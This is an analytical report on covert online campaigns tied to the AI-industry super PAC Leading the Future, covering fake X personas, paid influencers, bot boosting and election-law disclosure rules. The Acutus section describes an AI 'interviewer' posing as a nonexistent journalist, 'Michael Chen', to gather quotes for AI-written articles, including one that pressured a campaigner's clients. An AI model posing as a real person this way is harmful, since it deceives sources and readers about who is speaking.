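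In July, a group of OpenAI employees promised over $200,000 of their own money to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, Stan reports. If Brockman's donation alone made Leading the Future an arm of OpenAI, these employees' pledges would make the Guardrails Alliance one too. The best reply is that Brockman runs the company and gave roughly a hundred times as much. That is a good reason for politicians to give more attention to his donation, but it doesn't make it a donation from OpenAI.

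### Did OpenAI help create the super PAC?

Lehane, OpenAI's top political executive, took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need to shape industry-friendly policies, along with Brockman and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Obsolete quotes. *Wired* wrote that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future.

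Transformer reports that he was one of several people who advised on creating the whole network, including Build American AI. It adds that people in AI policy circles think he picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the super PAC, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. The lack of a denial isn't proof, but Vlasto would have been a natural choice because the two men had worked together on the crypto network Fairshake.

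Lehane describes a smaller role. He told *Wired* that he was "not involved" in the super PAC's daily operations or decisions, hadn't given it feedback since its launch, and wanted it to be an "independent outside thing". He said he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". The company's spokeswoman told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and is not currently involved.

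Lehane's history makes some people reluctant to accept this. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes how a magazine article about his work for Airbnb and the crypto industry stunned OpenAI employees who hadn't known about that work. The Tech Oversight Project calls the super PAC Lehane's "brainchild" and accuses OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating it.

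The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, more cautiously says that OpenAI's June statement "seemingly contradicts" the *Journal*'s reporting about Lehane. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because OpenAI wrote in the present tense that it "does not direct" the super PAC, and Lehane could have helped start it in 2025 and then had no further involvement.

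The statement is still misleading because it doesn't mention Lehane. Someone who read only the statement would think the Brockmans' donation was the only link. OpenAI did write that employees are free to give political organisations "advice" in a personal capacity, which may have been meant to cover him. But the claim to be acting in a personal capacity is much harder to accept for Lehane, whose job at OpenAI is the politics of AI, than for a researcher who helps a local candidate at weekends.

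One of OpenAI's denials conflicts with Transformer's reporting. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not "been involved with" Build American AI, but Transformer reports that Lehane advised on setting it up. Both can be true only if he wasn't advising on OpenAI's behalf, or if advice doesn't count as involvement.

It is less clear whether Lehane still has any power over the network. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that his understanding was that Leading the Future wouldn't exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could "kill" it in that form. He asked people to correct him if he was wrong, and according to Obsolete, nobody did. Silence on X is weak evidence, and the claim that Lehane could kill the super PAC seems doubtful, because Andreessen Horowitz has given twice as much as the Brockmans and the group carried on when the Brockmans' second donation didn't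 arrive.

The network's recent endorsements are better evidence of influence. In 2025 Leading the Future and its nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state ones. In spring 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI had suggested as one of the models for a federal law. So on these two laws the groups moved toward OpenAI's position. Their largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed both laws, according to Transformer.

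OpenAI may not have caused this shift. The Illinois bill had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, so the group gave up little by doing so, and both organisations may have been reacting to the growing popularity of state AI laws. Leading the Future also kept spending money on candidates who opposed strict regulation. Still, the shift is roughly what you'd expect if Leamer was right that the funders "have a say".

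### Did anyone at OpenAI know about the accounts?

The main evidence is that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly followed one or more of the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project also names him among the people who amplified the accounts' content, but it doesn't show a repost or say which account he shared. It wrongly calls him OpenAI's chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) gives his title in April as chief strategy officer, and Lovely uses the same title for him in June. This error doesn't disprove the claim about amplification, but without a repost as evidence, it is safer to say only that he reportedly followed one or more of the accounts.

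The follow suggests that Kwon, or someone who manages his account, had come across the "John Doomer" account and wanted to see more of its posts. People follow accounts that they agree with or find funny, but they also follow opponents to keep an eye on them, and "John Doomer" would have looked like an opponent to an AI executive who didn't know it was a sockpuppet. A follow doesn't show that Kwon knew who was running the account, let alone that he had asked for it to be created. Even a repost would show only that he was willing to spread that particular post.

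It would help to know when he followed the accounts. Someone who follows an anonymous account in its first few days, when it has hardly any followers, may well have heard about it from the people behind it, but once its posts have spread, anyone could find it.

Kwon's job is a reason to ask whether he knew who was paying for the accounts. Axios reported that in April OpenAI moved its government work into his part of the company. According to Lovely, on 1 June Kwon gave employees a preview of OpenAI's statement on political advocacy. OpenAI wrote in it that groups working on AI policy should be honest about whom they represent and should "not use tactics like astroturfing", meaning paid advocacy that looks like spontaneous public opinion. If Kwon already knew who was behind the accounts, he was showing employees a standard that he knew the super PAC's affiliate was breaking.

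It seems more likely that he didn't know. Reporters had already exposed other covert work by the network that spring, and the line about astroturfing was probably a response to those reports. Publishing that line would have been a strange risk if the company had known about the meme accounts.

Nothing made public so far shows that OpenAI ordered the accounts. Build American AI described the vendor as its own, and Leamer's remark that funders have a say is too general to show that any of them approved a meme. Stan reports that Brockman said in May he didn't agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions, but this doesn't show he was involved in them, since he could have learned about most of them from the news.

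### Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir

The difference between a company and its executives matters less for Andreessen Horowitz. The venture capital firm backed the launch under its own name, while Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale did so as individuals, according to Transformer. McCune joined the early conversations with Lehane and Brockman, so the firm was also involved in creating the super PAC.

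Leading the Future has often taken positions similar to Andreessen Horowitz's, including warnings about a "patchwork" of state laws. The firm declined to comment to Transformer on its relationship with the network. Although the firm is the super PAC's largest donor, there is no public evidence that anyone there knew about the X accounts.

The evidence linking Palantir to the super PAC is much weaker. It depends on Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, whom Transformer lists among the launch backers and describes as an investor. The super PAC's reports up to March 2026 don't itemise any donation from him. The Tech Oversight Project treats his announced support as a donation from Palantir when it calls the super PAC "funded by OpenAI and Palantir".

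## What other covert campaigns have been linked to the network?

Reporters have linked Leading the Future or Build American AI to five other efforts to influence opinion about AI while hiding who was behind them. The strength of the evidence varies widely. In one case the agency doing the work named its client, while in another it isn't known whether anyone paid for the work.

The term "dark money" properly covers only hidden donors, but critics on both sides tend to use it for undisclosed sponsorship and false identities too. In undisclosed sponsorship, a real person posts a message without saying that someone paid for it. A false identity is an invented speaker such as "John Doomer". Hidden donors probably mislead people least, since anyone can guess that a group called Build American AI will favour American AI companies. Viewers of an unlabelled sponsored video get no such warning. A false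 identity is worse still, because it misinforms people about who believes what.

### An earlier anonymous account

Johnston accused an anonymous Twitter account of targeting him. It was probably "Doomer Daylight", because his April article lists that account with Lehane, Leamer, Vlasto and Moffatt as operatives linked to the super PAC. He said the tweets were meant to make it look as if ordinary people opposed OpenAI's critics.

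He asserts the link there without presenting his evidence, and he quotes no reply from the network. The claim became more believable in June, when Build American AI admitted that its vendor had run similar anonymous accounts. But the remarks reporters quoted from that admission don't mention "Doomer Daylight".

### The Wire by Acutus

In April, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" at The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The sender asked for comment on an article about an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who found no sign that Chen existed. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, rated the email as "fully AI-generated".

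Johnston then ran all 94 of the site's articles through the same program. It rated 69% of them as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly so, leaving three that seemed to be written by people. Such detectors can be wrong, but the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, also suggested that it used AI. The code included a form for entering "AI Background Context", a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Johnston concluded that "Michael Chen" was this interviewer.

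Acutus had also left its editing records open to the public. In a typical case, an editor took 44 seconds to resolve all the problems an automated reviewer had flagged, and published the article 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site's operators published them anyway.

Some real people took part unknowingly. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of "independent journalists". In February "Chen" had also emailed PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

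The article about John Sherman, the campaigner who had talked on his podcast about people burning down data centres, criticised him and also named the clients of his video production firm, which has nothing to do with the podcast. It said Acutus had asked each client whether they would keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but one had "privately indicated" that it no longer did. Even clients who don't care about AI might drop a contractor to avoid emails like that.

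Johnston tried to identify the site's owner by checking who shared its articles. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an expert, and many of its articles suited his clients. In January, for example, it attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in the American drug trade, ten days before President Trump signed a law to rein them in. The drug makers' trade group PhRMA, a Novus client, had lobbied for that law, and the article's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements".

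The evidence that Novus was behind Acutus is fairly good, but the link between Novus and the AI industry is weaker. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called it "not a smoking gun". Novus lists Moffatt's consultancy, Targeted Victory, as a client, but could have been working for it on something else. Only about 15% of Acutus's articles, or roughly 14, were about AI, and the rest covered subjects such as crypto, nuclear energy and Senate races. Acutus looks more like a service that a public relations business offered to many clients than a project of the AI industry.

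Leading the Future then replied that a vendor had used Acutus without the super PAC's knowledge and no longer worked for it. This reply supplied much of the missing evidence. The super PAC would have had little reason to dismiss the vendor for using Acutus only for other clients, so some of the articles about AI were probably written for the network's benefit.

The super PAC didn't name the vendor but described the vendor's engagement as "with us". Johnston had found only that Novus worked for Targeted Victory, so either Novus also worked directly for the network or the vendor was another company that used Acutus. The site was still online in August but had published nothing since Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

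### $5,000 a video

About a week after the Acutus story, *Wired* published Taylor Lorenz's report on Build American AI's influencer campaign. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video that presented China's technological rise as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz the aim was to subtly shift public debate by framing Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

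This is the best-documented of the five links. An employee of the agency named the client and explained what the client wanted, so Lorenz didn't need to search source code for the connection.

The campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers for TikTok and Instagram and didn't disclose the sponsorship, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The choice makes sense because a left-wing viewer would probably ignore a warning about China from a group that AI investors fund, but might listen to a creator they already follow. The message would lose much of that advantage if the creator disclosed the $5,000 payment.

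The influencers were real people, though, and some may have believed what they said. Undisclosed political sponsorship is also common outside the AI industry. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran a sting in which 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment (*Pay to Say*). Clients who want influencers to label their ads evidently have to insist on it.

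Build American AI can't easily blame this campaign on a vendor acting alone, because the message was its own and, as Transformer noted, the agency said it reported directly to Vlasto. At most, the group could say it expected the agency to make sure the influencers labelled their posts.

### Pornbots

Between the Acutus story in April and the exposure of the two X accounts in June, Johnston also documented bots boosting social media posts affiliated with groups that Leading the Future backs. Obsolete calls the bots "pornbots named Melanie". Pornbots are automated accounts that use sexual pictures to draw people to pornography or scams.

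This is the weakest of the five cases, because nobody has identified a payer. Someone at the network could have bought the bots' help to make its posts look popular. A vendor could have bought it without the network's knowledge, to inflate the numbers it reported to its client. It is also possible that nobody paid, since spam accounts often repost unrelated material to look less like spam.

Other posts by the same bots could help show whether their overlap with the super PAC's groups was chance. It probably was if the bots boosted recipes and football clips just as often. If they mostly boosted those groups, somebody probably paid for it, but it would take a payment record to show who.

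### Urban Legend

The largest operation came to light in November, and most of it probably had nothing to do with Leading the Future. Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing company, pays influencers for each click or sign-up they bring in. It counts the clicks by giving influencers links that pass through mycreator.studio before reaching the article. Philip Dowdell of Model Republic searched X for posts with these links and found more than 8,000, most of them not about AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and over 80 influencers took part in them over more than a year.

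The evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns is strong. Many of the links end in a tag that names "urban_legend" as the source of the click, and one influencer who told *Wired* about working for the company had used links that passed through the same address. But the links don't show who hired Urban Legend.

Only one post named Build American AI. It suggests that the group was paying for at least one of the campaigns, but it is a poor example of covert influence because the influencer labelled it as an ad. Build American AI may have paid for some of the unlabelled posts too, but outsiders can't tell because Urban Legend declined to comment.

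The content of the other campaigns mostly suggests different clients. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which Leading the Future would be unlikely to fund because OpenAI's president is one of its main donors. Others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, an unlikely position for a group that was paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI, although supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Several campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, and promoted articles by one of its advisers.

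Some of the articles that the paid posts linked to were probably paid for too. Upward News, a site that sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours. Readers who followed such links could have mistaken both the post and the article for honest opinion.

A similar burst of posts in January 2026 shows why it's risky to blame every such campaign on the same people. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes how many influencers began attacking a Republican bill to review exports of advanced AI chips the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They "all seemed to be reading from the same script". But someone with an interest in chip exports had a much more obvious motive than Leading the Future, whose main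 concern is state AI laws.

### Blaming the vendor

The network's April excuse about a rogue vendor and its June admission about the meme accounts can both be true, since the two vendors may well have been different companies. But the Acutus episode makes the meme accounts harder to excuse. By late April the network's leaders knew that a vendor had embarrassed them with a fake reporter, and the obvious next step was to ask their other vendors whether they were running anything similar. "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb" were still up almost six weeks later, so either nobody asked or someone asked and let the accounts continue.

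Subcontracting makes it hard to say who is to blame because each person in the chain gives the next a goal but not a method. A donor pays for friendlier AI laws, and the super PAC gives some of the money to a nonprofit. The nonprofit hires an agency to spread its message, and the agency hires influencers or a smaller firm that makes memes. Someone near the bottom who has never met the donor decides that a picture of a rifle would get attention. The person who posted it can say that the client wanted attention, while everyone higher up can truthfully say that they never asked for a rifle.

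Political groups have ordinary reasons to hire contractors, because they grow quickly before an election and shrink after it, and few need a full-time meme maker. Those reasons are less convincing when the same people are on both sides of a contract. Moffatt's consultancy has used layers of organisations before. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that it set up a nonprofit, American Resolve, that seems to channel money to the consultancy itself. The article also examines the Digital First Project, which Leamer led before he joined Build American AI.

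Documents could show whether the deception was intended or resulted from poor supervision, but none of them is public. The deception was deliberate if the vendor's instructions described a fake extremist, or if someone at Build American AI approved the posts in advance. Monthly reports with screenshots of the posts would show that the client knew about them, at least after the fact. A contract that banned false identities, or an angry email to the vendor when the story broke, would suggest poor supervision instead.

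The network's behaviour is the best available guide to whether its leaders intended these campaigns. The influencer campaign was almost certainly intentional, because the agency behind it reports to one of the super PAC's two leaders. Acutus may have been the result of poor supervision. The network immediately said it was and dropped the vendor, and it would have been strange for its leaders to order a fake news site with so few readers. The meme accounts are probably closer to the influencer campaign, because Vlasto reportedly shared their content and Build American AI defended the posts as satire.

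The most realistic possibility may lie in between. A client can hire vendors known for aggressive work, ask for results and deliberately avoid learning the details. A client who does this repeatedly knows roughly what it is paying for, even if it hasn't quite ordered anyone to deceive people.

### Do the industry's opponents do the same?

Leading the Future has accused "dark money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation. The "dark money" part is correct, since the safety group Public First Action gave super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it won't name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

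Transformer concluded that the money that reached the super PACs must have come from other donors, because the group's only publicly known donor, Anthropic, gave its $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The condition has a limited effect, since the $20 million can pay for the group's other work and free the rest of what it raises for elections. It is also unclear who funded the group's second-quarter transfer to a super PAC that supported Bores.

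Public First Action has been less open about its donors than its main opponent, Leading the Future, whose super PACs name theirs. Transformer reports that Joe Lonsdale gave to the affiliated super PACs, which would explain why Leading the Future's own reports don't list him. The nonprofit Build American AI also hides its donors, but its known money came from Leading the Future, which makes it hard to see what that money bought. Public First Action is a nonprofit that funds a super PAC, so voters can't find out who paid for the election ads they are watching.

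Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the safety side, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He is right, but it looks bad for a group whose website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action declined to name its donors. A government accountability group has also raised concerns that DREAM NYC, a super PAC on the safety side, may have illegally coordinated with Alex Bores's campaign.

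Both sides also exaggerate their popularity, which is misleading but doesn't involve hiding who they are. Build American AI boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters after spending about $1 each on ads to recruit them, according to Transformer. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", though Anthropic, which funds it, was worth $380 billion.

The safety movement also pays for online content. The Frame Fellowship is a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make videos and posts about AI safety. It chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for early 2026, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by one of its founders. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second group of 14. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship, apparently the same one, that required 60% of the fellows' content to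 be about AI's effects on society. The newspaper also reported that the wider movement was sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the YouTuber Hank Green.

Other funders advertise similar offers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* invites creators to apply for money to make YouTube explainers or run a daily TikTok channel about AI. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, describes another programme that hoped to raise $800,000 and get 100 creators posting daily about the dangers of AI. Two organisations that work on AI risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had helped provide about 60% of the money.

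These programmes recruit in public, so they aren't covert in the way the China campaign was. But a viewer who comes across a fellow's video has probably never read the announcement, and a 60% quota does influence what fellows post. It's fair to judge the programmes by whether each sponsored video says who paid for it. Anyone who objects to Build American AI's unlabelled videos should want labels on these too.

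The two sides differ most in their use of false identities. No group that wants AI regulated is known to have used one like "Michael Chen" or "John Doomer". That could be partly because Johnston and Model Republic do much of the investigating, and they investigate the industry's side. Their data includes a small hint that they might find something on the other side too. Three of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, and someone presumably paid for those as well.

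Some of the industry's critics have overstated their case. PauseAI wrote that the trail of Acutus's ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". Johnston had actually found a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients shares a leader with a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund. Johnston's headline called the group "OpenAI’s super PAC", which made PauseAI's mistake easier to make.

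## Did the accounts break any law or platform rule?

The accounts probably broke no law. Federal disclosure rules for online political messages mostly cover paid advertising, and an ordinary post on X doesn't count as paid advertising, even if a political group paid someone to write it. "John Doomer" probably did break X's rule against using a fake identity to deceive people, but there is no sign that X acted on it.

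### Did the posts need a disclaimer?

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* requires political committees, such as super PACs, to include a disclaimer in any "public communication" saying who paid for it. Anyone else needs a disclaimer only if the public communication expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, or asks for contributions. The rule also covers "electioneering communications", but the FEC defines those as broadcast, cable or satellite messages, so posts on X don't count.

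The "John Doomer" post with the assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911" needed no disclaimer, because Build American AI, whose vendor ran the account, is a nonprofit and not a registered political committee, and the post, as Obsolete describes it, named no candidate and asked for no money.

The answer is the same for a typical "Doomers are dumb" post, such as the kind of Down syndrome meme The Tech Oversight Project describes. Even if the target had been a candidate, calling a politician stupid doesn't tell people how to vote. But the FEC treats a message as urging a vote if a reasonable person could read it no other way, so a meme about a candidate's fitness for office just before a primary would be a harder case. No such post from either account is publicly known.

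The confusion over whether the super PAC or the nonprofit admitted responsibility matters because, if Leading the Future had run the accounts itself, a post could have needed a disclaimer even if it mentioned no candidate. But this would apply only if the post counted as a public communication, and most online writing does not.

### What "placed for a fee" means

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an internet message is a "public communication" only if it is "placed or promoted for a fee on another person's website", app or advertising platform. Build American AI paid a vendor, and the vendor put posts on someone else's website. Under a literal reading of the rule, that could be placement for a fee.

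Under the usual, narrower reading, the fee has to buy space or reach from the website. That would cover a banner ad but not a post on a free account, even if the person writing the post draws a salary. This reading fits the FEC's approach in 2006, when it first extended its rules to paid internet messages but kept most online communication exempt, including blogs, emails and people's own websites.

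In 2022 the FEC proposed extending its disclaimer rules to messages "promoted for a fee", such as those that influencers or employees are paid to spread, according to JD Supra's *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements*. Campaign Legal Center supported the change and asked the FEC to make "crystal clear" that such messages need disclaimers, according to *CLC Files Comment on Federal Election Commission’s Technological Modernization Rulemaking*.

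The commissioners adopted the word but left out that example. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that their draft put no new requirements on influencers paid to post on their own accounts, unless someone also paid the platform to boost the post. Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, called the draft "a win for free speech on the internet". The final rule, the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), took effect in March 2024 and defines promotion for a fee as paying the website or platform to increase a message's circulation or prominence.

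The vendor's posts very likely fell outside the FEC's rule. The FEC defined "promoted" but not "placed", so a critic could argue that paying a person to post counts as placement. But that reading would make the definition of "promoted" almost redundant, and the commissioners knew about paid posters and chose not to add them to the rule.

Exempting ordinary posts is hard to defend from a reader's point of view. Platforms label boosted posts as ads, so readers can usually recognize them, but an ordinary post by "John Doomer" carries no such label. The argument for the exemption is that a broader rule might frighten ordinary people away from discussing politics online. A rule limited to professional vendors would avoid much of that problem.

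### If a post had urged a vote

If "Doomers are dumb" had posted "Vote against Alex Bores" before his congressional primary, the post would have been express advocacy. The disclaimer rule covers express advocacy by anyone, including nonprofits, but only in public communications, so a post that nobody paid to promote would probably still not have needed a disclaimer.

If Build American AI had paid X to boost the post, the post would have needed a disclaimer, generally visible without clicking, saying who paid for it and that no candidate had authorised it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this duty falls on whoever pays to place the message, even if someone else created it, so Build American AI couldn't have avoided it by pointing to the vendor.

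The reporting rules are stricter. The FEC defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly urges a candidate's election or defeat, made without coordinating with a candidate or party. The definition covers more than public communications, and the exemption for unpaid online activity doesn't apply to a paid vendor. A nonprofit that spends more than $250 on such messages in a year has to report the spending to the FEC and identify whom it paid.

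| Post | Disclaimer needed? | Must the payer report it to the FEC? |
|---|---|---|
| The rifle post or the Down syndrome meme, as published | No | No |
| The same post, if Build American AI had paid X to boost it | No | No |
| "Vote against Alex Bores", unboosted | Probably not | Yes, if spending passes $250 in a year |
| "Vote against Alex Bores", boosted | Yes | Yes, if spending passes $250 in a year |
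| Any political post that the super PAC paid X to boost | Yes | Yes |

A single post urging a vote could therefore have led to the vendor being named in a public filing, even though the post's readers would still have seen no notice. A group that wanted to keep its vendor secret had good reason to post only insults and avoid urging a vote.

### Will the payment ever become public?

A super PAC must give the FEC the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment, as Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) explains. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) covers $13.4 million of spending in the first three months of the year. If the super PAC hired the meme vendor directly, the vendor should be named in such a report.

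Build American AI hired the vendor. As a 501(c)(4), it reports its ordinary spending in an annual tax return, Form 990. If it uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due on 17 May 2027, but it can get an extension to 15 November 2027, a year after the midterm elections.

Build American AI's tax return will show total spending in broad categories such as advertising, and will name only the five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. Two meme accounts probably didn't cost that much. The group also paid for a national ad campaign and an influencer campaign, and the agencies for those campaigns could easily fill the five places. If the vendor behind the accounts made the list because of other work for the group, its entry might read "digital marketing" and wouldn't have to mention the accounts. If the vendor was a subcontractor, the return would name only the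 agency that hired it.

The nonprofit's 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026, even with an extension, and the nonprofit has to give a copy to anyone who asks. The return could help only if the vendor started work in 2025, and nobody has published when "John Doomer" began posting.

So the routine filings will probably never identify the payment. A leak, a lawsuit or a subpoena might.

### The complaint about shell companies

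Campaign Legal Center filed its FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big on 5 May 2026, four weeks before the exposé. It doesn't concern the meme accounts. Build American AI appears in it only as background, and nobody has shown any connection between the meme vendor and the companies named in the complaint.

Campaign Legal Center found that Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. (The complaint gives two totals for Summit Ridge, $4,152,882 and $4,123,003, and only the lower one matches the percentage.) Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent client outside the Leading the Future network.

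Paying one company isn't illegal. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC allowed a committee to report only its main vendor, not the vendor's subcontractors. That vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet those conditions and that the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

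The list of services supports the suspicion. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, television ads, direct mail and payment processing fees, among other things. A new company could arrange all of that as a general contractor, but it is odd for an advertising firm to bill a client for payment processing, and the charge makes Lantern look more like an account that money passes through.

The complaint has weaker evidence than some of the precedents it cites. In one, the FEC reached a settlement over Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana, which had paid a phone-bank firm through its media company. Jenkins admitted that he had done so to hide the firm, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Campaign Legal Center has no such admission and doesn't name a hidden vendor, but infers that one exists from the dates, addresses and payments.

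Its donor figures also need care because it seems to count Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under its two founders' names. This doesn't affect the argument about vendors. More usefully, it lists a $250,000 gift to American Mission from Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale.

Campaign Legal Center has accused other political groups of the same practice. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, it suggests that a group called Lead Left hid its vendors because they would have revealed which party was behind it. Leading the Future openly supports candidates in both parties, so it would need a different motive. One guess is that some Democratic consultants might not want their other clients to know they work for AI investors.

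The network's formal answer isn't public. The FEC gives the accused 15 days to respond but keeps its cases confidential until it closes them. It doesn't appear to have announced a decision on this one.

The FEC couldn't have ruled on the complaint when it arrived. The commission has six seats and needs four votes to act, but it had had fewer than four members since 30 April 2025. By October only two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, were left, according to the LobbyComply Blog. President Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but the Senate hadn't scheduled their confirmation by the beginning of May, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Without a quorum the FEC can't investigate, issue fines or give formal legal guidance, so it can't settle what "placed for a fee" means. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*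 (2026), Broussard urged the Senate and the administration to act on the nominees immediately.

Confirming both nominees would give the FEC exactly four members, so every decision would have to be unanimous. Commissioners have split on this question before. In 2022, three voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must name a subcontractor only when the main vendor is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center is challenging that dismissal in court. Its current complaint describes Lantern and Summit Ridge as little more than conduits, so it might meet even this narrower test.

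Federal law lets a complainant sue the FEC if it fails to act on a complaint within 120 days. For Campaign Legal Center's complaint, that period ended on 2 September. If a court ruled that the delay was unlawful and the FEC still did nothing, Campaign Legal Center could sue the super PACs directly.

### Consumer protection, impersonation and threats

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects people who are paid to recommend a product to disclose the payment. Its guides define "product" broadly enough to include a company or an industry, so they might apply to paid praise for AI companies. But the FTC's power covers deception in commerce, and a meme that calls AI's critics stupid doesn't sell anything. Courts also protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. The FTC has little authority over genuine nonprofits, although a commercial vendor couldn't use that defence.

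Impersonation laws are a poor fit because "John Doomer" was an invented person, and the account's operator didn't use anyone else's name or face. California, for example, makes it a crime to impersonate "another actual person" online in order to harm, threaten or defraud someone.

Federal election law bars a candidate's campaign from falsely claiming to speak for a rival candidate or party in a way that damages them. "John Doomer" claimed to speak for neither, and no campaign is known to have hired the vendor. The ban doesn't protect people who want AI regulated, because they are a loose movement rather than a candidate or party. They would also struggle to sue for defamation, because the group is too large for a reader to take the posts as a claim about any one member.

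The rifle post could have been criminal only as a threat or as incitement. Incitement requires speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The post paired a picture of a gun with a slogan and gave no target or time. It may have been reckless, but it falls well short of incitement.

### X's rules

X can forbid things that the government can't. It allows pseudonyms, but its authenticity rules forbid using a fake identity to deceive others. "Doomers are dumb" probably complied, since its operator stayed anonymous but didn't pretend to hold someone else's views. "John Doomer" was an invented critic run for the people he claimed to oppose, which is much closer to what the rule forbids. Build American AI's best defence is that the account was an obvious joke, though Johnston says the people who commented didn't realise this.

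Calling the accounts "parody" is a weak defence under X's rules. The parody rule covers accounts that depict a real person, group or organisation, and since April 2025 X has required them to begin their display names with a word such as "parody" or "fake". "John Doomer" didn't do that, so the account broke the labelling rule if it counted as a parody of a real group. If it didn't count as one, the parody rule gave it no protection and the ban on deceptive identities still applied.

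X also lets one operator run several accounts, as long as they don't artificially boost one another. No published evidence shows that these two did.

"Doomers are dumb" may have had a bigger problem with X's policy on hateful conduct, which forbids degrading people because of a disability. Even if the memes were aimed at AI's critics, as the operator could argue, they used people with Down syndrome to represent stupidity, and the policy also covers harmful stereotypes. The rifle post might also have broken X's rules on violent content, which are broader than the criminal law and can cover veiled threats.

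Both accounts were still up on 4 June, the day after the exposé. Later coverage doesn't seem to mention X suspending or labelling them, or to establish whether they are still online. If they are gone, their profile pages would help show whether X suspended them or their owners deleted them, because X displays a different message in each case.

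## Did the accounts influence anyone?

The two accounts probably changed very few minds before Lorenz and Johnston exposed them on 3 June. Their influence is hard to estimate more exactly because the coverage by Obsolete, Transformer and The Tech Oversight Project gives no follower counts or views for either account. Indirect signs suggest a small audience, mostly of people who already had firm opinions about AI.

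### Who saw the posts?

The best clue to the accounts' reach is The Tech Oversight Project's claim that almost everyone amplifying the content was affiliated with Leading the Future. If that is right, few outsiders shared the memes. A repost by Vlasto would still have reached his followers, but since he is a super PAC strategist, they are presumably journalists, lobbyists and others who work in politics, not undecided voters.

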